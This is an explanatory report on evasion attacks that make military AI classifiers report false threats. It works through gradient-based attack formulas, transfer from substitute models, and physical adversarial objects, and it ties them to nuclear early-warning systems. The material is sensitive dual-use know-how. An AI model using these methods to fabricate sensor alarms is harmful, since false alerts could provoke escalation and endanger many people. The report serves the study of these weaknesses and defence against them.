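# Evasion attacks that make military AI sensors report false threats

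## What an evasion attack is and when it produces a false threat

An evasion attack is an attempt to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong answer by changing its input rather than the model itself. In 2004, two groups of researchers showed that the simple spam filters of the time were vulnerable to such attacks, and about a decade later others found the same weakness in neural networks that recognise images. This matters to armed forces because they are investing heavily in trained models to sort what their cameras, radars and infrared satellites record. Nuclear-armed states are also interested in using such models to detect threats early.

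The attacker may want to hide something real, such as a missile launcher that a drone has photographed, or to make something harmless register as a threat. Published research deals mostly with hiding. Much less is known about false threats, even though a warning system that reports a nuclear attack when none is under way could do far more damage than a drone that fails to detect a launcher.

### From measurement to alert

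In this invented example (real systems and their numbers are secret), a satellite watches for the heat of missile launches. Its infrared sensor measures brightness across a grid, and one patch is unusually bright. A classifier, a model that has learned from past examples to assign readings to categories, takes in the grid and gives the category "missile launch" a score of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The designers have set a threshold of 0.90, so the reading is labeled "missile launch" and an alert appears on an operator's screen. A score of 0.89 would have produced the label "harmless" and no alert. An operator who receives only the alert does not know whether the score was 0.93 or 0.99.

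The chain can fail by reporting a threat that is not there (a false positive, or false alarm) or by missing one that is there (a false negative). Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes the false positive that worries nuclear analysts, in which an AI model in an early warning system identifies an attack when there is none.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Imagine that the satellite records 100 real launches and 100,000 harmless heat sources, such as fires and sunlight on cloud:

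| Threshold | Launches the system reports | Launches it misses (false negatives) | False alarms (false positives) | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99 | 1 | 500 | 83% |
| 0.90 | 95 | 5 | 40 | 30% |
| 0.99 | 80 | 20 | 2 | 2% |

At the lowest threshold, only one harmless source in 200 causes a false alarm, but five alerts out of six are false because harmless sources outnumber launches by a thousand to one. The imbalance is far worse for a real attack on one's own country. Engineers plot the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms at each threshold, which gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic. Choosing a threshold only picks a point on that curve, so designers need a better classifier or more evidence to reduce missed launches and false alarms at the same time.

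None of these rates measures how often an attacker would succeed, because they describe readings from nature and ordinary activity, while an attacker searches for unusual readings that the classifier gets wrong. A stricter threshold makes such readings harder to find but doesn't rule them out. One of the early methods, from 2013, searched for the inputs that a classifier would get wrong with the most confidence, rather than stopping at inputs that barely crossed the threshold.

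### The attacker's goal, knowledge and access

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for these attacks. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies them by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, can control and knows. Evasion happens at the deployment stage, after training has finished. It is an "integrity violation", meaning that the system keeps running but its output serves the attacker. An input that someone has altered to produce such an output is called an adversarial example. The other two goals listed for attacks on classifiers are making the system unavailable and extracting private information from it.

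The goal can be written down exactly. Let *x* be the original reading, *f*(*x*) the label that the classifier gives it, and *δ* the change that the attacker makes. In the formulation that gave adversarial examples their name, the attacker looks for the smallest *δ* for which

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*,

where *t* is the wrong label the attacker wants. To fabricate a threat, the attacker starts from a harmless *x* and sets *t* to "missile launch". To hide a launch, the attacker starts from a real one and needs only that *f*(*x* + *δ*) is something other than "missile launch". So fabrication calls for a targeted attack, one that aims at a chosen wrong answer, while any error at all may do for hiding. If the classifier has only two labels, this difference disappears. If it distinguishes fifty types of vehicle, the difference is large: a hidden launcher may pass as any of 49 other things, but a fabricated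 launcher has to come out as a launcher. A success rate for hiding therefore can't simply be carried over to fabrication.

The word "evasion" suggests hiding, and the recorded real attacks are mostly attempts to hide. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. All 100 were attempts to get past the detector, and the attackers had used only cropping, masking and blurring, with no optimisation. A laboratory attack on face recognition is closer to a false positive, because its printed eyeglass frames could make the system identify the wearer as somebody else, as well as keep the wearer from being recognised.

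Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its internal parameters and training data. Researchers study this case because it shows the worst that could happen. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's internals. Vassilev and colleagues mostly consider an attacker who can still send inputs to the model and read its answers, as any customer of a commercial image-recognition service can. They report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Nobody outside a military warning centre can send it a thousand trial readings, so an attacker would more plausibly train a substitute model, build the adversarial example on that, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real target. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks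 Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the RAND Corporation, use "black-box" for this harder case, in which the attacker cannot query the target. They expect a real adversary to know some facts about the target but not others.

The attacker also needs access, either to the data after the sensor has recorded it or to the scene that the sensor observes. Changing stored or transmitted data gives control over every pixel, but the attacker must first break into the network that carries it. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker with that access could also do more destructive things, and they therefore assume that an adversary would have to work physically, with paint, stickers or reflective surfaces. A physical attack needs no break-in, but the change must remain effective at different distances and angles, in different lighting, and despite the limits of the sensor. NIST's scheme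 treats infrared, lidar (laser ranging) and synthetic aperture radar, which builds pictures from radar echoes, as kinds of image. Its categories therefore cover the main military sensors, although the physical attacks it describes were all on ordinary cameras.

### Other ways to get a false threat

Several other things can put a nonexistent missile on a screen, and they call for different remedies.

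Data poisoning happens earlier than evasion and, unlike evasion, changes what the model learns. The Israeli research institute INSS (2026) defines it as the intentional manipulation of training datasets, pre-trained models or upstream stores of knowledge, and stresses that users may never see the manipulated material, only its later effects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* lists both attacks as dangers to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry leaders' orders. In its account, data is poisoned before deployment, and adversarial examples distort early-warning analysis afterwards. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, since the attacker plants a trigger during training and shows it to the model later. The distinction is also less clear in systems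 that keep learning. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes that operators periodically retrain a model on data from its own operation. In such a system, an altered reading that fools the classifier could, if nobody catches it, corrupt the training data for the next version.

A network intruder who controls the warning computer can write "missile launch" straight to the screen without fooling a classifier. NIST leaves attacks on the host platform to conventional cybersecurity. However, a break-in can also deliver an evasion attack if the intruder changes pixels on their way to the classifier.

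Jamming floods a sensor with noise so that it returns little or no useful data. A jammed radar may well alarm its operators, but no classifier has labelled anything a missile.

Zhang and colleagues count decoys among adversarial attacks on AI, because one side in their scenario uses them to force false positives on the other. That grouping makes sense for planning a battle, but it hides a difference in what causes the error. Suppose an army sets out an inflatable tank with a heater inside. A classifier that labels the infrared image "tank" has made the same mistake an experienced analyst would make. The decoy exploits the sensor or the scene, so the evidence itself is misleading. Now suppose someone paints a pattern on the roof of a shed, and the classifier returns "tank" while every analyst who looks at the picture says "shed". This error comes from what the model learned and not from the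 evidence, so only the shed is an adversarial example in the strict sense. Retraining the model might fix the error about the shed, but it would do little about the inflatable tank, for which the army needs a different kind of sensor or a closer look.

The comparison with a human analyst separates most cases, but it is a rough test. Few people can read a radar image with confidence, and some sensor data has no form that a person could judge. An attacker can also paint a pattern on a decoy.

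Finally, a false threat may occur without an attacker. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, describes vision models that "see" things that are not there, producing false positives in threat detection. NIST's taxonomy excludes such errors. To the operator, an alert caused by such an error may look exactly like one caused by an attack.

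### Saltini's "single tampered data point"

A year earlier, Alice Saltini, who works on AI and nuclear risk, wrote in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (2024) that evasion exploits imperfections in a model, "causing false identification in detection systems from even a single tampered data point". The statement is sound but easy to misread.

In machine learning, a data point is usually one whole input, such as an image or a radar return, rather than a single pixel. Her sentence comes straight after a description of poisoning, in which attackers manipulate the training data, so here the data point is an input the model receives in use, not a training example. An evasion attacker needs to alter only one such input, but may change a great many of its pixels. The "imperfections" lie in the patterns the model learned in training, some of which have little to do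 with what people look for in a picture. They are not coding errors that a programmer could find and patch.

Saltini's example is the modification of drone imagery to disguise an adversary's mobile missile launcher. This is a false negative, and the attacker would need access to the imagery data to modify it. Later in the same commentary, Saltini warns that compromised surveillance systems feeding into NC3 could lead to "a false perception of an imminent threat", but there she is discussing cyber attacks in general. The reasoning behind her imagery example extends in principle to fabricated threats, because changing a label can create a false threat as well as hide a real one, but this is not evidence that anyone has fabricated one.

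An attacker may also need more than one wrong output to raise an alarm. Altering one input changes one output, so if a system waits for several consistent readings, the attacker would have to alter several inputs. A painted object does this for as long as it stays in the sensor's view, whereas an altered image file affects only one reading.

Saltini holds that attacking an AI system often takes less expertise and fewer resources than building it did. Zhang and colleagues at RAND seem much less worried about adversarial attacks that hide objects, because these attacks demand a lot of knowledge and cheaper conventional methods often work better. Both views can be right, since an attack may cost less than training the model and still cost more than a camouflage net. But the RAND team left false positives for future work, so their conclusions don't cover attacks that make a sensor report a false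 threat.

### Why anyone would want a false alarm

The simplest motive for causing false detections is to waste an opponent's effort. In a scenario described by Zhang and colleagues, analysts review every positive detection, so each false one takes up their time. Enough false detections there will overwhelm the analysts and force their side to ignore the AI system altogether.

An attacker may want that outcome. Once a sensor is known for false alarms, its owners can ignore it or raise its threshold. In the invented table above, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 removes 38 false alarms but misses 15 more launches. A run of false positives can therefore lead to false negatives later, which would help a state that is preparing a real attack.

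Provocation is a stranger motive. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) warns that a false perception of imminent threat could trigger an unintended or escalatory response. Provoking that response looks close to suicidal for a nuclear rival, because it would invite retaliation for an attack it had not launched. A third party that wants two other states to fight has less to lose. Saltini quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, on the danger that technology used in and against nuclear command structures could lead to mistake or miscalculation, "not least through the intervention of malicious third parties". Nakamitsu was speaking of interference in general, not specifically of fooled classifiers.

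All these attackers risk scrutiny that a successful hiding attack avoids, because a false alarm gets people to look. Zhang and colleagues add that the defender could use the false positives as a ready-made set of adversarial examples for retraining the model. This is a serious drawback for an attacker who hopes to waste analysts' time for months, but it matters much less to one who needs the alarm to hold for only a few minutes.

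## The panda labelled a gibbon: why small changes move a classifier

An attacker who wants a false alarm has to find a change that makes the classifier label a harmless reading a "missile launch". Random changes almost never do this. Successful methods use the target model, or a copy of it, to calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value, and then change all the pixels at once. The early experiments, from 2013 and 2014, applied these methods to stored data, mostly public collections of photographs and handwritten digits, rather than to physical objects or military sensors.

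### From PDF files to the panda

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), first presented at a conference in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues set out to get malicious PDF files past a detector. The detector gives each file a score and flags the file if the score reaches zero. The method starts from a malicious file and uses the gradient of the score to find the direction of change that lowers it fastest. It takes a small step in that direction, computes the gradient again, and repeats. If a step goes beyond the maximum distance allowed from the original file, the algorithm moves back to that limit.

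The detector counted keywords in each file, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Adding 5 to 10 keywords still produced false negatives for almost every malicious file, using a linear detector that wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files. The same method also altered a handwritten "3" until a linear classifier took it for a "7", although it hardly looked like a 7. The plain method worked less well on neural networks, because their score was nearly flat far from the boundary and the search had no slope to follow. Adding a term that pulled the search towards known legitimate files allowed it to progress again.

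*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave adversarial examples their name. The researchers altered photographs until AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, labelled every one of them "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or less than two levels on the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary image file. This was a targeted attack because the researchers chose the label. They also ran a hiding attack, in which photographs of cars were no longer recognised as cars.

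Random noise did far less damage than tailored changes. The classifier still got about half of the handwritten digits right when noise had made them hardly readable, but it got none right after tailored changes about a sixteenth as large.

Each of these examples took a slow search. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a faster method and demonstrated it on a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, another image network, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change that no viewer could see, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The network labelled the change on its own, a square of coloured speckle, "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so the speckle did not contain a gibbon that the network could recognise.

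The network gave the gibbon label much higher confidence than it had given the panda label. The 0.90 alert threshold from the satellite example above would have rejected the correct label and accepted the false one.

### The fast gradient sign method

The shortcut is a single formula for the change *δ*:

*δ* = *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

- *x* is the input, such as the pixel values of the panda photograph, and *y* is its correct label.
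- *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. They stay fixed during the attack.
- *J* is the cost, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. Training consists of lowering it.
- ∇ₓ *J* is the gradient of the cost with respect to the input. It holds one number per pixel, which gives the rate at which the cost rises as that pixel gets brighter.
- "sign" throws away the size of each of those numbers and keeps only the plus or minus.
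- *ε* is the size of the change. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly *ε*, up or down. For the panda it was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

The attack keeps *θ* fixed and adjusts *x*, using almost the same gradient that training uses to adjust *θ*, so it takes little more computation than a single training step.

This version pushes the input away from the correct label and does not control where it ends up. Nobody asked for a gibbon. To fabricate a threat, the attacker puts the wanted label *t* in place of *y* and steps downhill instead of uphill, so that the model's answer moves towards *t*:

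*δ* = −*ε* · sign(∇ₓ *J*(*θ*, *x*, *t*))

One step is crude, because the gradient describes the cost only in the immediate neighbourhood of *x*. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of 63–69% for the one-step method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for values of *ε* from 2 to 32 grey levels. A sixteenfold larger step thus made little difference. The iterated version takes many small steps of size *α* and recalculates the gradient after each:

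*x*ₖ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₖ − *α* · sign(∇ₓ *J*(*θ*, *x*ₖ, *t*)))

Here "clip" keeps each pixel within *ε* of its original value. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits the targeted and iterated form to Kurakin and colleagues (2016), although the PDF attack had already combined small steps with a limit on total distance.

### Ten thousand small pushes

An invented example shows how such small changes can have such a large effect. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, *s*. The classifier in this example has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01, and labels a scene a threat if *s* is above 0. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the score to a probability, so a harmless scene that scores −3 has a threat probability of 4.7%.

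| Change to each of the 10,000 inputs | Effect on the score | New score | Threat probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 0.04, up or down at random | typically 0.04 either way | about −3 | 4.6–4.9% |
| 0.04, in the direction of its weight | +4 | +1 | 73% |
| 0.052, in the direction of its weight | +5.2 | +2.2 | 90% |
| 0.076, in the direction of its weight | +7.6 | +4.6 | 99% |

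Each push of 0.04 moves the score by only 0.0004. If all 10,000 pushes match the signs of their weights, the score moves by 4. If their directions are random, most of them cancel out, and the typical change grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, which gives 100 × 0.0004 = 0.04. The attacker therefore moves the score 100 times as far as random pushes typically would, and with a million inputs the factor would be 1,000.

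A designer who tests this classifier with random sensor noise will find it very stable but learn almost nothing about how it behaves under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise also gave little or no protection. A digit network that had never seen altered images misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples, while two networks trained on images with random noise as large as the adversarial changes misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%.

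The last two rows of the table show that a stricter threshold hinders this attacker only slightly. If the threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the attacker has to change each input by 0.076 instead of 0.052, but the defender misses more launches.

Real linear classifiers fail in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell a handwritten 3 from a 7, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits. When they altered the images with a single gradient step, it misclassified 99%, although people could still read the digits. The step changed pixels by a quarter of the full range from black to white, much more than in the panda image, partly because these images have only 784 pixels to spread the effect over.

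### An airplane in pure noise

In the panda experiment, a network mistook one animal for another. Another experiment in the same paper is closer to a false threat, because the network reported objects where there were none. Goodfellow and colleagues gave 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained to recognise digits. For 98.35% of them, the network assigned some digit a probability above one half, and its average confidence in these mistakes was 92.8%. A network trained on small colour photographs in ten categories did the same for 93.4% of 1,000 noise images.

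An attacker using noise alone could not choose which object the network reported. About half the false positives in the colour experiment were frogs, and none were airplanes, ships or trucks. But when the researchers changed the noise by one gradient step towards the label "airplane", the network reported an airplane in 24.7% of attempts, so an attacker would need about four tries. Airplanes were the hardest category, and every attempt succeeded for trucks and frogs.

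The researchers then trained a network until it rejected all the plain noise, but noise adjusted by a gradient step still fooled it. Retraining a classifier on past false alarms may therefore leave it open to noise that an attacker has adjusted. A person who looks at such an image sees only static, so the attack would work only where nobody checks the image or where the data have no form that a person can read.

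### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks fail because they behave much like the linear classifier in the example. Designers build networks from parts that respond almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the gradient direction, they found that the wrong answers filled long, unbroken stretches, not the rare pockets, hard to find by random sampling, that Szegedy and colleagues had pictured. A method that takes little computation and relies on a linear approximation would also be unlikely to work so often if networks were highly irregular.

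They also tested a radial basis function network, whose units respond strongly only to inputs close to particular learned points. It still misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, so a typical mistake would have fallen below any usual alert threshold. Such networks also generalise poorly, and the researchers could not train deep versions that both resisted attack and fitted their data.

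*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tests the linear explanation directly. Many image networks divide the input space into small regions. The network is exactly linear inside each region, and its slope changes at the borders. Sotoudeh and Thakur developed a way to find every border on the straight line between an image and its adversarial version. If the linear explanation were literally true, this line would cross no borders, but it crossed many, and more than a line of the same length in a random direction. The slope along the line also differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks hardened against attack had up to five times fewer borders, so they were more linear than ordinary networks, even though linearity is supposed to cause the weakness.

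Their result rules out the claim that an image and its adversarial version lie in a single region where the network is linear. Many small changes can still add up to a large effect if most of them keep pushing the output in the intended direction as the input moves, which an iterated attack checks at every step. This account assumes that the model gives weight to thousands of faint patterns, without explaining why training would produce such a model.

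### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer an answer: the faint patterns really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number. With two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*, for some *ρ* above 0.

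It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst permitted change *δ*:

E[min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*, for some *γ* above 0.

Ordinary training rewards features that help predict the label, whether or not they are robust to small changes. A cat's ears are both useful and robust. A faint texture that happens to be more common in photographs of cats may be just as useful, but people do not notice it, and a tiny change can reverse it.

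Their main experiment tested whether such patterns carry real information. The researchers took training images, for example a dog, and altered each one slightly so that an ordinary network labelled it as something else, say "cat". They then gave each altered image its new label, so the collection looked mislabelled to a human. A new network trained only on this collection reached good accuracy on ordinary, unaltered photographs. It could not have learned what a cat is from pictures that visibly showed dogs, so it must have learned from the tiny alterations, which therefore contained patterns that also occur in real cats.

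In a companion experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that a hardened network relied on. A network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images was fairly accurate and much harder to fool.

If this is right, a launch classifier could learn a faint pattern in the infrared background of its training data that correlates with launches and that no analyst has ever noticed. An attacker who added this pattern to a harmless scene would be giving the model something that, judged by its training data, is real evidence of a launch. Training the model to be more accurate would not remove the problem, because using the pattern improves accuracy.

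Researchers dispute how much of the phenomenon this explains. Ilyas and colleagues concede in a footnote that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite a researcher who built some that exploit no such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of trained weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects to the word "feature", arguing that if these patterns were as useful as ordinary image content, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of these patterns are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

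A newer proposal is that small changes work because of how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has internal dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features must then overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. Ordinary images activate few features at a time, so the overlap does little harm. An attacker can activate many unrelated features at once, in combinations that never occur in nature, until their side effects add up to the label the attacker wants. This would explain why the changes look like noise to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes only that superposition is "at least one causal factor", so other explanations may also apply.

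### Geometry in many dimensions

A third group of explanations attributes this sensitivity to small changes to the number of dimensions in the input space, regardless of what the model has learned. An image with 1,000 pixels is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. In a three-dimensional ball, 97% of the volume lies deeper than 1% of the radius below the surface. That share falls to 37% in 100 dimensions and 0.004% in 1,000. If the ball contains all the inputs that a model labels "harmless" and its surface is the border with "threat", almost every harmless point in 1,000 dimensions lies very close to the border.

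Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built an artificial task to study the effect. Each point lies on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, which share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3, and a network has to decide which sphere the point is on. After training on 50 million points, their network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Yet a gradient search found mistakes on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Nearly every point was close to an error, even though errors were too rare for random testing to find any.

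They also proved that this has to happen on their spheres. If a model labels a share *p* of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to its nearest mistake is at most about

Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*n*,

where *n* is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, which grows very slowly as *p* approaches 1. The limit holds for any model.

If the inner sphere stands for harmless scenes, each mistake on it is a false alarm. In the invented satellite table, the strictest threshold cut false alarms from 500 to 2 per 100,000 harmless sources. On a sphere of 500 dimensions, the same improvement would raise the limit on the average distance to a false alarm only from 0.115 to 0.184. For a model already at the limit, a 250-fold drop in natural false alarms would make the change an attacker needs at most about 1.6 times as large. Gilmer and colleagues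 found that the networks they trained came close to this limit.

Several papers generalise the argument. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) shows that, in high dimensions, almost all points on a sphere lie close to any set that is not too small. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes the underlying effect, called concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, the share of points that lie far from a set covering half the space shrinks exponentially with distance. According to *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Higham and Gorban, 2020), a model can avoid this vulnerability only if its data are tightly concentrated or if it bases its decision on few enough variables. That would favour a warning classifier that uses a few measured quantities over one that uses a whole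 image, though the former would also have less information to recognise a launch.

Real images occupy a small, highly structured part of the space of possible pixel values rather than spreading evenly over a sphere, so the theorems may not apply to them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that high-dimensional geometry likely does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Even on the spheres, a simpler network suited to the task learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples when it was given unlimited training data. The geometry also does not explain why an image that fools one model should fool another.

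### Attacking without the target model

Secrecy protects a military model less when adversarial examples built on a substitute model also fool it. A secret model would be fairly safe if every adversarial example depended on the quirks of one set of weights, but much less so if models trained on similar data learn similar faint patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues suggest. Goodfellow and colleagues give a related reason to expect transfer. They argue that different networks trained on the same data all resemble the linear classifier that data would produce.

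In the first tests, adversarial examples transferred between models, but very unevenly. Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial digits on each of six models and fed them to the other five. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87%. Digits built on one neural network fooled a smaller one of the same design 20.3% of the time, but digits built on the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network.

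A false threat carries over to the second model only if that model makes the same error as the first. Goodfellow and colleagues showed a linear classifier adversarial digits that had fooled a deep network, and it gave the same wrong digit in 54.6% of cases. The radial basis function network did so in only 16.0%. When the linear classifier and the deep network were both wrong, they agreed 84.6% of the time. These results show that models often make the same error, but the attacks aimed at any error, so they do not show how often a label chosen in advance would carry over.

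The PDF attack shows that an attacker may not need full knowledge of the detector. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute on 100 files, a fifth of the number used to train the real detector, and their attacks succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge. They labelled the files by querying the real detector, but got similar results using the files' true labels and no queries. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), the method also extends to models that have no gradient, such as decision trees, because the attacker can run it on a substitute that has one.

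But this attacker knew which keywords the detector counted and what type of model it was, and could collect files of the same kind. Anyone attacking a missile-warning satellite would need comparable infrared recordings and a good guess at how the system processes them. RAND later measured how much such gaps in knowledge hindered attackers in overhead surveillance.

Running several models helps little if they all learned from the same data, so their agreement is weak evidence that a threat is real. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve digit-recognition networks that differed only in random elements of training, such as their starting points. The combined system misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples built against all twelve networks and 87.9% of those built against just one.

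### Larger and newer models

These experiments used networks that are tiny by the standards of 2026, but even among them, size alone did not help. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of cars so that a classifier built on a network of about a billion parameters, enormous for 2013, missed the cars. On the artificial spheres, a network with eight layers stayed close to the same theoretical limit as one with two. A larger network has more capacity to represent a function that resists attack, but ordinary training does not reward learning one, so engineers turned to training on adversarial examples.

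Recent theory suggests that the weakness will persist. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition is normal in widely used designs. ResNet-18, a common image network, chooses among 1,000 labels using 512 internal dimensions. Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, chooses among more than 128,000 word fragments using 4,096. A vision-language model, which answers in text about the images it receives, usually contains such a language model and would inherit the crowding. A classifier with only the labels "launch" and "harmless" has no such crowding at its output, but it may have it in its inner layers, where the paper also reports superposition.

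This argument rests on the structure of the models, and a ratio of labels to dimensions does not give the size of change an attacker would need. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* describes adversarial examples as present in essentially all neural networks, but the works it cites in support are from 2014 and 2015. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) covers a whole family of image models, but a result about most of a family may not hold for a model that was deliberately hardened. A military buyer therefore has good reason to suspect that a new model has the same weakness, but would have to attack it, with false threats as the chosen label, to find out how serious the weakness is.

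## The turtle labelled a rifle: false threats from physical objects

An attacker who alters a physical object rarely knows exactly where the camera will be or how the light will fall. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) showed in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that an attack can still work under these conditions. They altered the surface colours of a 3D-printed turtle and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. An image classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16, and recognised a turtle in 2. The classifier recognised a turtle with ordinary colours every time.

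This was a fabricated threat, because a harmless object received a weapon's label. That label named a weapon only by chance, since the researchers had picked "rifle" at random from the labels the classifier could give.

### Why a moving camera defeats simpler attacks

Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that some adversarial images still fool a classifier after someone prints them and photographs the printout with a phone. But they photographed the page almost straight on and used printed markers to straighten and crop each picture before classifying it. Other researchers found that such images often stopped fooling classifiers when the angle or lighting changed.

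The invented linear classifier with 10,000 inputs shows why. Changes of 0.04, each matched to the sign of its weight, raised its score by 4. Suppose the camera moves slightly, so that each change lands on a neighbouring input. If neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, about half the changes push the score the wrong way. The total effect falls to about 0.04, the same as random noise, so the classifier still labels the scene harmless.

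An attacker who knows that the camera will be in one of two positions can plan for both. At about half the points on the object, the weights for the two views have the same sign, so one change helps in both. At the other points, a change that helps in one view does equal harm in the other, so the attacker leaves those points unchanged. The score now rises by 2 in each view instead of 4, and the attacker can make up the difference by doubling the size of the changes. With 100 unrelated views, the changes would have to be about 0.5 instead of 0.04. Views of a real object have much more in common than this, but Athalye and colleagues still found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change.

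### Optimising over many views at once

Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, finds a single surface colouring that works well on average over a whole range of views. With *t* again standing for the wrong label the attacker wants, the attacker chooses the altered colouring *x*′ that maximises

E over *v* in *V* of [ log P(*t* | *v*(*x*′)) − *λ* · ‖LAB(*v*(*x*′)) − LAB(*v*(*x*))‖ ].

- *x* is the original colouring of the object.
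- *v* is one way of viewing it, with a particular angle, distance and lighting, and *V* is the range of views the attacker expects. *v*(*x*′) is the picture that reaches the classifier.
- P(*t* | *v*(*x*′)) is the probability that the classifier gives to the label *t* for that picture.
- The last part measures how different the altered object looks from the original. LAB is a colour scale on which equal distances look roughly equally different to people, and *λ* sets how much the attacker cares about this.
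- E is the average over all the views.

The attacker wants the classifier to label the object a rifle as confidently as possible from every side, while the object still looks like a turtle.

The researchers found such a colouring by rendering the object on a computer in batches of 40 poses. At each step, they adjusted the colours along the gradient averaged over the batch, then replaced at least eight of the poses. For the printed objects, the simulated views included every rotation, lighting from half to twice the normal brightness, camera noise, and the 3D printer's colour errors. The farthest simulated camera was only a fifth farther away than the nearest.

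The classifier was InceptionV3, a public network that correctly labels 78% of the photographs in a standard ImageNet test. The attack was white-box because the researchers used the model's gradients, and they reported no test of the turtle on any other model. The classifier gave their second printed object, a baseball, the intended label of espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. In simulation, they tried 200 combinations of object and label and got the intended label in 83.4% of views on average, with large differences between combinations.

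When the attack on the turtle didn't produce the label "rifle", it often produced a related one. "Revolver" was the most common of these, followed by "holster" and "assault rifle". A system that raises an alarm for any weapon would therefore also have counted some of the 16 other errors as threats.

### Making a detector see something that is not there

InceptionV3 gives every picture one of its labels, and it has no label for "nothing here". The turtle was the main object in each photograph. A surveillance camera covers a wide scene that may contain many objects or none, so its operators need an object detector, a model that locates and labels any objects in an image.

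Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, explain how YOLO v2, a fast detector of the time, detects objects. It divides the picture into 19 × 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. For every box, it estimates the probability that the box contains any object and the probability of each of 80 labels. It multiplies the object probability by the highest label probability and discards the box if the result is below a threshold.

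An attacker can fabricate a stop sign by getting a high stop-sign score in only one of this detector's boxes, while hiding a real sign requires keeping that score low in every box. But to fabricate a sign, the attacker has to raise both probabilities from almost nothing.

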